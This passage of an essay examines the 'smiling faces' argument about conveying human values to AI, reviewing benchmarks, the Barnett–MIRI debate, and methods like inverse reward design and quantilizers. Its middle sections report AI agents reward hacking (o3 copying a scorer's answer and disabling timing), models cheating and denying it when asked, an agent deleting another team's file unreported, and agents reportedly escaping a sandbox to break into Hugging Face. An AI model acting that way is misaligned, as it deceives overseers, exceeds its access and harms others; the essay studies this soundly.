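Whether each model accepted the judgement depended almost entirely on the profession, which made almost no difference to people. Claude accepted it mainly about firefighters, and GPT-4o mainly about construction workers. The averages hide this distinction and make both models look somewhat stricter than people.

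The best measurement of consistency in current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and asked each question several times.

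The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of question variants counted only if the model got every variant right on all four tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The five models could solve every family when the researchers counted the best of four tries, so lack of ability doesn't explain the lower scores.

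Passing a family takes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will pass

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of families. The real models did much better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

Asking a model three times and taking the majority answer cuts a 3% error rate to about 0.3% if the errors are random, but it does little when they are concentrated on variants that the model nearly always gets wrong. A machine searching for high scores can submit such a variant repeatedly. Suppose a model judges whether objects count as smiles, and another machine submits 100 unacceptable variants. Even if each has only an independent 3% chance of being accepted, at least one will be accepted about 95% of the time. An average accuracy of 97% on the objects that happen to turn up therefore doesn't show how well the judge resists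 deliberate attempts to get past it, which depends on its consistency across variants.

Most of the exam's questions test counting, reading and following instructions, and few concern the boundary of a concept. The exam also overstates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because at least one of five earlier models had got each of the original questions wrong. It is still relevant to Hibbard's proposal, because his machine was supposed to learn happiness partly from faces, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text.

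### Putting the 2008 examples to a model

Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on Yudkowsky's own cases, though one would be easy to write. A researcher could describe a molecular smiley-face, a face surgically wired into a permanent smile, and a tiny program whose happiness counter is at a googolplex, then ask a model whether each is an instance of human happiness. Current models would very probably answer no in all three cases.

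This would be evidence against part of the 2008 argument. The rival category in *Magical Categories* includes molecular smiley-faces, so a model that rejects them and can explain why has information that excludes that category. Hibbard predicted in 2006 that a sufficiently intelligent learner would classify such things the way people do.

But language models train on text from the web, which has included *Magical Categories* since 2008, along with years of discussion about it. A model might reject the molecular smiley-face because its training text gives this as the right answer. A fair test would need new cases of the same kind, such as a fungus that tightens people's cheek muscles into a smile, or laughing people grown without the parts of the brain needed for feeling.

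It would also need to vary the purpose, for example by asking the model twice whether the Mona Lisa counts as smiling, once for a museum catalogue and once for a machine that will fill the world with whatever counts as smiling. A person would answer yes and then no. A model that did the same across many new objects would be tracking the designers' purposes, something that labels alone can't teach according to the third premise.

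Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a few right answers prove less about a model than about a person. Write f*(x) for the correct verdict on a case x, and f(x) for the verdict of whoever is taking the test. A small set of questions S is enough to establish understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

for every f that a test-taker might plausibly have. With people, this often works because they misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, they can pass the same questions without having the concept.

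This is the first premise of the smiling-faces argument with the roles reversed. The examiner now has to infer the model's category from a handful of labelled examples that the model supplies. An examiner whose inductive bias comes from a lifetime of dealing with people may infer the wrong category.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. One model correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's would probably do better. A correct definition would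 still be weak evidence about how a model classifies unfamiliar cases.

A verbal test also doesn't cover perception. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, used a search to adjust pictures until they strongly changed how models described their own state. The pictures were 256 pixels on a side, the same size as the example in *Magical Categories*, and they look like noise to people. When models were asked what some of them showed, the answers included kittens, hearts, smiley faces and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. The search wasn't aiming for smiles, and the published descriptions are only a selection. Still, a model that correctly rejects a molecular smiley-face described in words might mistake noise for a smiling woman.

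## Knowing a concept and being guided by it

A model that correctly answers that a molecular smiley face isn't human happiness might still help to make one. People disagree about how far the correct answer counts against the 2008 argument, partly because some are considering whether the model knows the concept and others whether the concept guides what it does.

A system *models* human values if it represents them well enough to predict what people will welcome and what they will object to, as a good con artist does. A system *reports* human values if designers can describe an outcome to it and get back a reliable verdict, which they could use as a measure of value. A system *acts* on human values if they guide what it does. A system can model human values without reporting them, because it might give deceptive answers or none. It can also report them without acting on them, just as a heavy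 smoker can give excellent advice about cigarettes without following it.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more optimistic about alignment. He rejected some readers' interpretation that he was accusing MIRI of having expected AI not to understand human values. He agreed that MIRI's researchers had never thought modelling those values was the problem, and that they had always expected extra difficulty in making an AI care about them.

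He argued that MIRI had treated reporting how much we value an outcome as a hard problem in its own right, under the name *value identification*. Solving it would mean having a function that does this for any outcome, accurately enough that engineers could safely give the function to a machine to maximise.

Barnett quoted several older texts as evidence. In 2016, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

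Barnett also relied on Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), about a machine that resets time until it produces the future its user specified. The user wants to save their mother from a burning building, but specifies only that she should get further from its centre. A button for rejecting regrettable futures doesn't help, because a falling beam can crush the user before they press it. In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a finite description would cover all the judgements "you would make". Barnett took this to mean that the standard was ordinary human judgement, rather than a perfected version of it.

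He thought GPT-4 came close to that standard. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intention behind an instruction, and anyone could read its judgments. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising human value, or that value identification was fully solved. But he expected that models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and he offered to bet on it.

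### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a person would give a thumbs-up. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because designers must put a wish into the AI's *preferences*. He thought they had no reliable way to do this, and that more could go wrong the more information the wish contained. He said better prediction would not solve this problem, just as smoother ball bearings would not make a perpetual-motion machine work.

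The first part of this answer missed Barnett's point, since he hadn't said that MIRI thought prediction was hard. The second part is a real objection, and another participant in the discussion gave a good response to it. The goal's complexity should be measured relative to what the machine already knows. Suppose that a full description of human values takes 10 million bits, but a trained model already has a million concepts and one of them is close to those values. Picking out that concept takes only log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, but so does picking out "whatever people can be brought to approve of". Broad training therefore makes both the intended goal and similar wrong goals far easier to specify.

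Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, expected preferences to be harder to instil than beliefs. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will make predictions that fail, but an AI with bad preferences can predict just as well as one with good preferences. A critic objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour as consistently as they penalise wrong predictions. Bensinger replied that an AI whose real goal was to calculate digits of pi might behave well because it had worked out that its programmers wanted this, which would leave them with nothing to penalise. His reply applies only to an AI that already has such a goal and can plan around its training.

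Ten years earlier, Bensinger had published an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". MIRI's defenders cited it to show that their position was older than language models. Barnett correctly pointed out that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about its objective, and that the failure comes from the objective being wrong. Bensinger's main point was that a machine's later understanding can't repair an objective that programmers wrote before the machine understood anything. Language models weaken that point, because they understood a good deal about human values while engineers could still easily retrain them.

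Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. He said this surprise had changed some of their models of AI, but denied that AI's skill with language solved a major part of alignment. Yudkowsky thought the news was bad overall. He thought models that reason in English might help a little, but he considered deep learning so opaque that its success was a large step backwards.

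Soares set a higher standard for reporting than Barnett did. He said the hard part had always been picking out concepts that stay good when a powerful optimiser pursues them, rather than knowing whom to call when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought ordinary people couldn't pick out such concepts directly either. He recalled predicting in 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. He suggested a tougher test, in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more.

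A high standard makes sense if a machine will maximise the verdicts, because a score can be accurate on ordinary cases and still be wrong about the cases it rates highest. But that standard also makes GPT-4's answers almost irrelevant by definition, and Barnett complained that the older texts hadn't set it that high.

One of Barnett's critics remarked that a short program could also get verdicts on what's good by phoning a random person, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Others replied that the person would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the planning system and check every step of the plan. This is a real advantage if the system takes the model's verdicts into account.

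### What the 2006 and 2008 texts claim

*Magical Categories* fits Barnett's reading better than it fits the slogan about the genie. In it, Yudkowsky describes a novice who thinks the task is to force an AI to do what you want instead of following its own desires, and answers that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he means conveying the boundaries of categories like "good". One critic summarised this as the claim that the AI won't care *because* it won't know.

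The emails of June 2006 support MIRI on a different point. In them, Yudkowsky conceded that a superintelligence could tell molecular smiley-faces from human smiles, so he already assumed it would be able to model the difference. Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky assumed this.

The two texts are consistent given Hibbard's 2001 design, which separates the planner from the recogniser. The machine may know what people would prefer and still act on whatever the recogniser reports. The 2008 argument is therefore mainly about what the recogniser reports, and Barnett is right that Yudkowsky presented getting this right as very hard.

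It's less clear what Yudkowsky wanted the machine to report. He wrote in 2008 that nobody has imagined most of the borderline cases, and that settling them would take "full-fledged moral arguments". One participant in the 2023 discussion therefore distinguished what people say when you ask about their values from what they would conclude after long reflection. GPT-4 can supply the first, but it would have to do original moral thinking to supply the second. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had later described the easier problem of telling an AI how to complete one limited task, such as curing cancer, without killing the patients. Yudkowsky still considered that problem "insanely difficult", and GPT-4 was clear progress on it.

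Yudkowsky also told Hibbard in the 2006 email that getting the classification he wanted would require putting additional information into the AI before it encountered the new cases. Hibbard planned to do this with labelled examples. Pretraining on human writing adds far more information, without anyone labelling smiles. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that a solution had to go beyond learning from human-labelled data, but he didn't consider pretraining.

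Neither the post nor the email describes a machine that can state what its designers want and then does something else. MIRI's defenders can point to the end of the post, where a machine with a perfect concept of a smile still causes a disaster, but that machine acts faithfully on the category it was given.

### Models that cheat and can say so

One participant in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. This is hard to tell with a chatbot, because it helps people by writing what a helpful assistant would write. It is easier with an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running programs and using other tools, because researchers can compare its actions with its answers about what people would want.

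The evaluation group METR made this comparison with OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program timed o3's program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

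On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. In those cases it may have misunderstood the task, which would fit the 2008 argument.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. In the second set, o3 could often read the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have given o3 the idea.

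METR also added one of four instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When told that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. With only 20 runs per version, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 cheated the most among five models from the same period, often after being told not to.

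These results are good evidence that a model can report an intention without acting on it, but they don't show what o3 was trying to do. METR points out that o3 earned no reward for its score on these tests, so the cheating was probably a habit that had been rewarded in training. o3 may also have interpreted the tasks as a game that welcomed unconventional solutions, and METR thought o3 could probably recognize that the scientific scenario was contrived. But people who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way (though people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late).

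Later models have not always been as candid as o3. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. This is a problem for Barnett's argument, because he distinguished reporting human values from merely modelling them by saying that a system that only models them might lie. A model that judges hypothetical outcomes well but lies about its own conduct is a much less useful source of verdicts.

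### Whether the gap can be closed

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report.

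The table shows seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
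| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini is unlikely to understand so much less about what users want, although the published figures don't include a test of that. The three Google models also differ greatly from one another. If language models were bound to ignore intentions they understand, even the best of them should cheat often. These differences are strong evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating, at least in situations like these.

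Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), if the tasks are independent and each is as tempting as Gray Swan's. A single case can also be serious. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR had called the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively benign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that the same tendency will do more harm when the stakes are higher.

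How deep the gap is depends on what has changed inside the models that rarely cheat. Their training may have made them guided more by what users intend, or it may have taught them to avoid the kinds of cheating developers look for. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating the monitor misses, and that if obvious cheating disappeared, researchers would need to look harder for the subtle kind.

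In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Strict instructions with explicit consequences cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own computer systems.

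Agents that rarely cheat in one situation can cheat often in an unfamiliar one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Part of this could be because they reasonably inferred that whoever set the task didn't mind. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

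So developers can reduce the gap substantially, but the low rates don't yet hold reliably in new circumstances. None of these experiments shows whether better training would fix that.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They now argue mainly that training shapes an AI's motives in ways its developers can't predict, just as evolution produced people who enjoy ice cream, rather than that a recogniser learns the wrong category. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. They also argue that an AI's friendly answers are weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it gave such answers.

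In a comment on one of his allegorical dialogues, Yudkowsky wrote that training doesn't determine which motivation a system learns, because many motivations fit the data. This is the first premise of the smiling-faces argument, applied to motives instead of categories, and it has the same weakness as other counting arguments. A reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, if training on long tasks doesn't guarantee the motives developers want, it doesn't guarantee the coherent, dangerous ones Yudkowsky fears either.

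Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering almost no evidence from real systems. The book's online appendix does list some cases, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien drives; Barnett and colleagues reply that they are all recognisably human faults. Cheating and flattery do look nothing like a taste for molecular smiley-faces, but human faults aren't necessarily safe. A commenter on the essay observed that one selfish person with superhuman intelligence could be disastrous.

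They answer the point about friendly behaviour with an analogy. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but you wouldn't believe it without specific evidence. The analogy works well against the idea that today's models are all secretly hostile, but less well for a model that has been caught cheating after describing cheating as wrong. In that case you do have specific evidence, though of a much smaller fault than a plan to kill people.

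The critics also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised among people who all consider lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. This difference is a good reason to expect motives closer to the training data than evolution would suggest, but it doesn't establish how close. o3 was also trained directly, and it learned to cheat though its developers didn't want it to.

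Yudkowsky and Soares cite the strange behaviour of models given exotic prompts as a sign of how a more powerful AI might behave in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues answer that nothing suggests a superintelligence's environment would select inputs to make it fail. That may be true, but in the smiling-faces argument the machine's own search selects the inputs. Their answer works for systems that don't search hard for high scores, such as most chatbots.

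The largest disagreement is about trial and error. According to the book, engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period rather than a sharp break. During it, AI would be like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and people could notice and fix its faults. They add that models became much easier to control this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. One reply was that learning to align weak models a little better each year doesn't remove the need to succeed with the first one that could overpower humanity. Gray Swan's results show that repeated correction can work on faults people know how to test for, but not whether it would work on an AI with a reason and the ability to hide its faults.

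Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that good behaviour now is compatible with disaster later. Defenders answered that any theory is testable only against a rival that predicts something different, and that a more optimistic theory may predict the same behaviour until the end. That reply fairly describes the claim about superintelligence. But the claim that current training leaves motives undetermined predicts that present models' good conduct will often break down in situations unlike those in training. Vaid's teams are early evidence for this prediction, and an agent that kept refusing to cheat after watching its teammates get away with cheating would be evidence against it.

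## Methods for conveying the intended boundary

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people could not convey a category like "good" to a machine by labelling examples or writing a definition. The obvious alternative is to let the machine ask. He considered this for a machine whose maker values paperclips. The machine would show its maker each doubtful object and count a "yes" as success. He thought this would fail but only hinted at why, telling readers to look at the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'".

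The terms "asking", "me" and "yes" each have a boundary of their own. "Asking" might include asking someone the machine has drugged, "me" might include a copy of the maker, and "yes" might include a recording. Such readings become dangerous when a machine gains from one answer and can influence which answer it gets. Methods meant to improve on labels and definitions differ in whether they create this situation.

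### Finding the rival rules and asking which was meant

An ordinary network learns one rule that fits its labels and does not show which other rules would also fit. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead train a network to find several rules, then ask a person which is right. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds fit equally well. A person can choose between the two rules by labelling a single photograph of a cow in the desert.

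The network has one set of features but several last layers, called heads, which each give their own verdict. All the heads learn to match the labels. They also see unlabelled pictures from the place where the network will be used, and training penalises them if their verdicts on these pictures are statistically related. The penalty is the *mutual information* between the verdicts a and b of two heads:

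I = Σ P(a, b) log₂( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

The mutual information between two heads' verdicts is zero when one head's verdict reveals nothing about the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because one head could use the same cue as the other and reverse every verdict on the unlabelled pictures. The program then picks the pictures on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

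Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in the labelled pictures. Their method scored 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With four extra labels, it did better than last-layer retraining did with 128. It was less successful at recognising blond hair on the original benchmark, where it scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% there when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% when they tuned it without them.

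Stuart Armstrong's company Aligned AI built a similar test, HappyFaces, which is described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the face and the word conflict. A program must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, and its score is their average accuracy when all four combinations of expression and word are equally common. A program that learned only the words would score 0.75, because it would be right about every word and half the expressions.

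Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were conflicting. Lee and colleagues' method works best at around 50%, because expressions and words are then independent and the two correct classifiers receive no penalty. At 10%, the correct classifiers agree on 90% of the pictures and share about 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1, so the penalty pushes the heads away from them.

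One commenter thought ordinary clustering might be enough. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and match two to the labels. But each of the other two groups could count as happy or not, so four classifiers would fit the labels, although the benchmark requires only two. With 20 unlabelled groups, about a million classifiers would fit. Twenty yes-or-no questions could still identify the intended one, if somebody had an example from every group.

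This answers the first two premises of the smiling-faces argument well, because the choice is no longer left to the machine's inductive bias without anyone noticing. The fourth premise is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has photographs of things that only a more powerful machine could make. Aligned AI hopes that later methods will work from a single picture, or even from one the machine predicts. A machine that plans has to represent what its plans would produce, so its plans could supply the missing examples if engineers can read them.

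*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on an agent that had learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. The agent explored 50 levels without reward, each with the coin in a random place. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

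After more training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. The standard agent managed 59.1%, and a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, managed 55.5%. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, without a human choosing between them, reached 65.4%. The researchers say this solves the CoinRun challenge. That claim is too strong, because the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though it may have died in some of them.

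Yudkowsky's question matters little in these experiments because the engineers decide who answers and how to record the answer, and the system gets no more reward for one answer than for another. It would matter more if the engineers rewarded an agent according to whichever candidate the person picked. The agent could then gain by showing the person misleading pictures so that they picked running right, which is easier than fetching coins.

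### Treating a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start with a reward that a designer has already written. They treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If r is the written reward and r* the intended one, they assume that

P(r | r*) is proportional to exp(β × V)

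where V is how well a robot following r would do in the training environment, judged by r*, and β measures the designer's skill. If two possible intentions agree about everything that could happen in training, the written reward can't distinguish them, and the robot should keep both in mind.

In their experiments, a designer trains a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. The robot is then placed on a map where 5% of the squares are lava. The designer forgot about lava, so the written reward doesn't indicate its value. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. A short route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour around the lava takes nine steps.

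| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Detour | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A robot that plans for the average case takes the short route, just as it would with no uncertainty about lava. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst case, which favours the detour. Robots that did this entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hibbard's 2001 design has a similar weakness if the planner receives only the recogniser's outputs, because the planner then lacks the information needed to tell when those outputs might be wrong.

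Applied to smiles, the method would keep both "upturned mouth" and "human with an upturned mouth" as possible intentions. Molecular smiley-faces are worthless under the second, so a cautious machine would make people smile instead. This blocks the fifth premise, that the machine makes whatever scores well and is easy to produce, even if no one has labelled a molecule. It also helps with the third premise, though less. Anna's and Ben's labels left the odds between their values at 3 to 1, and a cautious machine would avoid drugged smiles while any real doubt remained. But this works only if at least one candidate intention distinguishes drugged smiles from others.

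Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution also has a drawback, because their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They expect the key improvement to come from asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare candidate rewards.

In the original method, the only evidence is a reward that the designer wrote before the robot started running, so nothing the robot does can change it. If the robot also asks follow-up questions, it may be able to influence the answers.

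### Staying close to familiar cases

A more cautious learner could treat anything unfamiliar as outside the category. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. A person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these labels, but so does "primes between 3 and 19", which admits only seven numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it is a list that allows nothing new. A *conservative concept* is a fairly simple rule that admits as few things as possible.

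The advantage of a narrow rule is that nobody has to think of every bad case. If a machine learns such a rule from five safe burritos, the rule may exclude poisoned ones even if nobody has mentioned poison. For smiles, the rule might require a human head and real pleasure. The machine would also have to apply the rule to the causes of its pictures, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

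Such a learner has to penalise how much the category covers, including things that nobody has labelled. A commenter suggested that it is just a classifier that heavily penalises false positives. But on photographs of people, cats and boats, "upturned mouth" produces no false positives, so counting each false positive as 100 errors would make no difference.

Arbital extends the idea to plans, so that a machine would prefer familiar methods as well as familiar results. Such a machine might make people smile with existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. That is better than molecular smiley-faces, but few designers would accept it. Conservatism therefore answers the fourth premise, about unfamiliar objects, better than the third, since familiar things can also violate people's values.

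Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposed limiting the search instead of the concept. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts with a distribution D of actions, such as those people have demonstrated. It ranks them by the proxy score, takes the top fraction q and picks one at random in proportion to D. It therefore chooses any action a with probability

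Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If c(a) is a harm that the proxy ignores and its average under D is k, then its average under Q is at most k/q. For example, if one demonstrated plan in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous plan. Over 1,000 independent choices, the risk of at least one disaster could still reach about 10%.

In the earlier example of rare glitches, picking the top candidate out of 100,000 gives an average true value of 1.1. Picking at random from the top 1% gives about 1.9, because glitches make up only about 1% of that group.

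Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. If the proxy can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitating the demonstrations has a guarantee. Adding an imitation score to the proxy score isn't safe either, since a high enough proxy score can still favour an action that nobody demonstrated. *when to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing is otherwise the best compromise because it achieves the highest proxy score under any given cap on how much more often an agent may choose an action than people do.

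Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the proxy in all three. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from limited demonstrations and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

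If no human plan for making people smile involves molecular machinery, D(a) is zero for plans that do, and a quantilizer never chooses them, however high the recogniser's score. It also never chooses useful plans that people would never have tried. A milder limit on optimisation might keep more of the benefit. Marklund and colleagues prove that such a limit can help, but their proof doesn't establish how strict it should be.

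Like inverse reward design, a quantilizer relies on past human behaviour, so it doesn't need to ask people questions. If manipulating people is rare in the demonstrations, it will stay fairly rare in the quantilizer's behaviour. Arbital also suggests that a machine could flag unusual steps in its plans for a person to approve. Yudkowsky's question applies here too, because the machine may gain from a plan that the person would reject if they understood it.

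### Continuing to ask as the system changes

By June 2006, Hibbard wanted the relearning in his 2004 design to continue even if people became superintelligent. Marklund and colleagues also favour updating an agent's objective while it acts. People can object to what they see the agent do, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for other evidence of what people want. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about catastrophe for a fixed objective and leave open whether continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

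Repeated feedback directly addresses the fourth premise, but it depends on people seeing a problem in time and on their answers staying informative. Suppose a user says "yes" to 90% of the plans they would approve of on reflection and to 10% of the others. Each honest "yes" multiplies the odds that a plan is acceptable by 9. If the machine pressures the user until they always say "yes", then

P(yes | acceptable) = P(yes | unacceptable) = 1

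and the answer no longer changes the odds. A machine that wants acceptable plans, and understands this, gains no evidence by applying pressure. A machine that counts yeses does gain. So does one that applies pressure and still multiplies the odds by 9.

The engineers therefore have to specify what makes an answer unreliable as evidence. This is a smaller task than describing all human values, but it is difficult for the same reason. Explaining a plan's benefits to people changes their answers, and so does flattering them. Whether an explanation informs or manipulates depends partly on what people value, so "honest answer" is itself an unnatural category.

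Yudkowsky mentions in a 2006 email that designers could ask how they would have classified the examples if they had known more or thought faster, instead of relying on their actual answers. He says this leads to his idea of coherent extrapolated volition. The method still doesn't define whose judgment to extrapolate. One commenter in 2008 imagined identifying himself to a machine by his DNA, rough brain scans and records of his life. In his scenario, the machine meets another superintelligence, which simulates vast numbers of beings that fit the description but care about sorting pebbles correctly, and the first machine joins in the sorting.

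Developers of most current systems can limit a model's influence over its feedback by collecting judgements between rounds of training, from people the model can't contact, about answers it has already given. But feedback can go wrong even when the model has no plan to influence it, as probably happened with the ChatGPT update that made it flatter users. A system can also tamper with its feedback without being superintelligent, as o3 did when it disabled the step that timed its program. Yudkowsky's question applies to any competent system that has access to the process that records its success and a tendency to exploit it.

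### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

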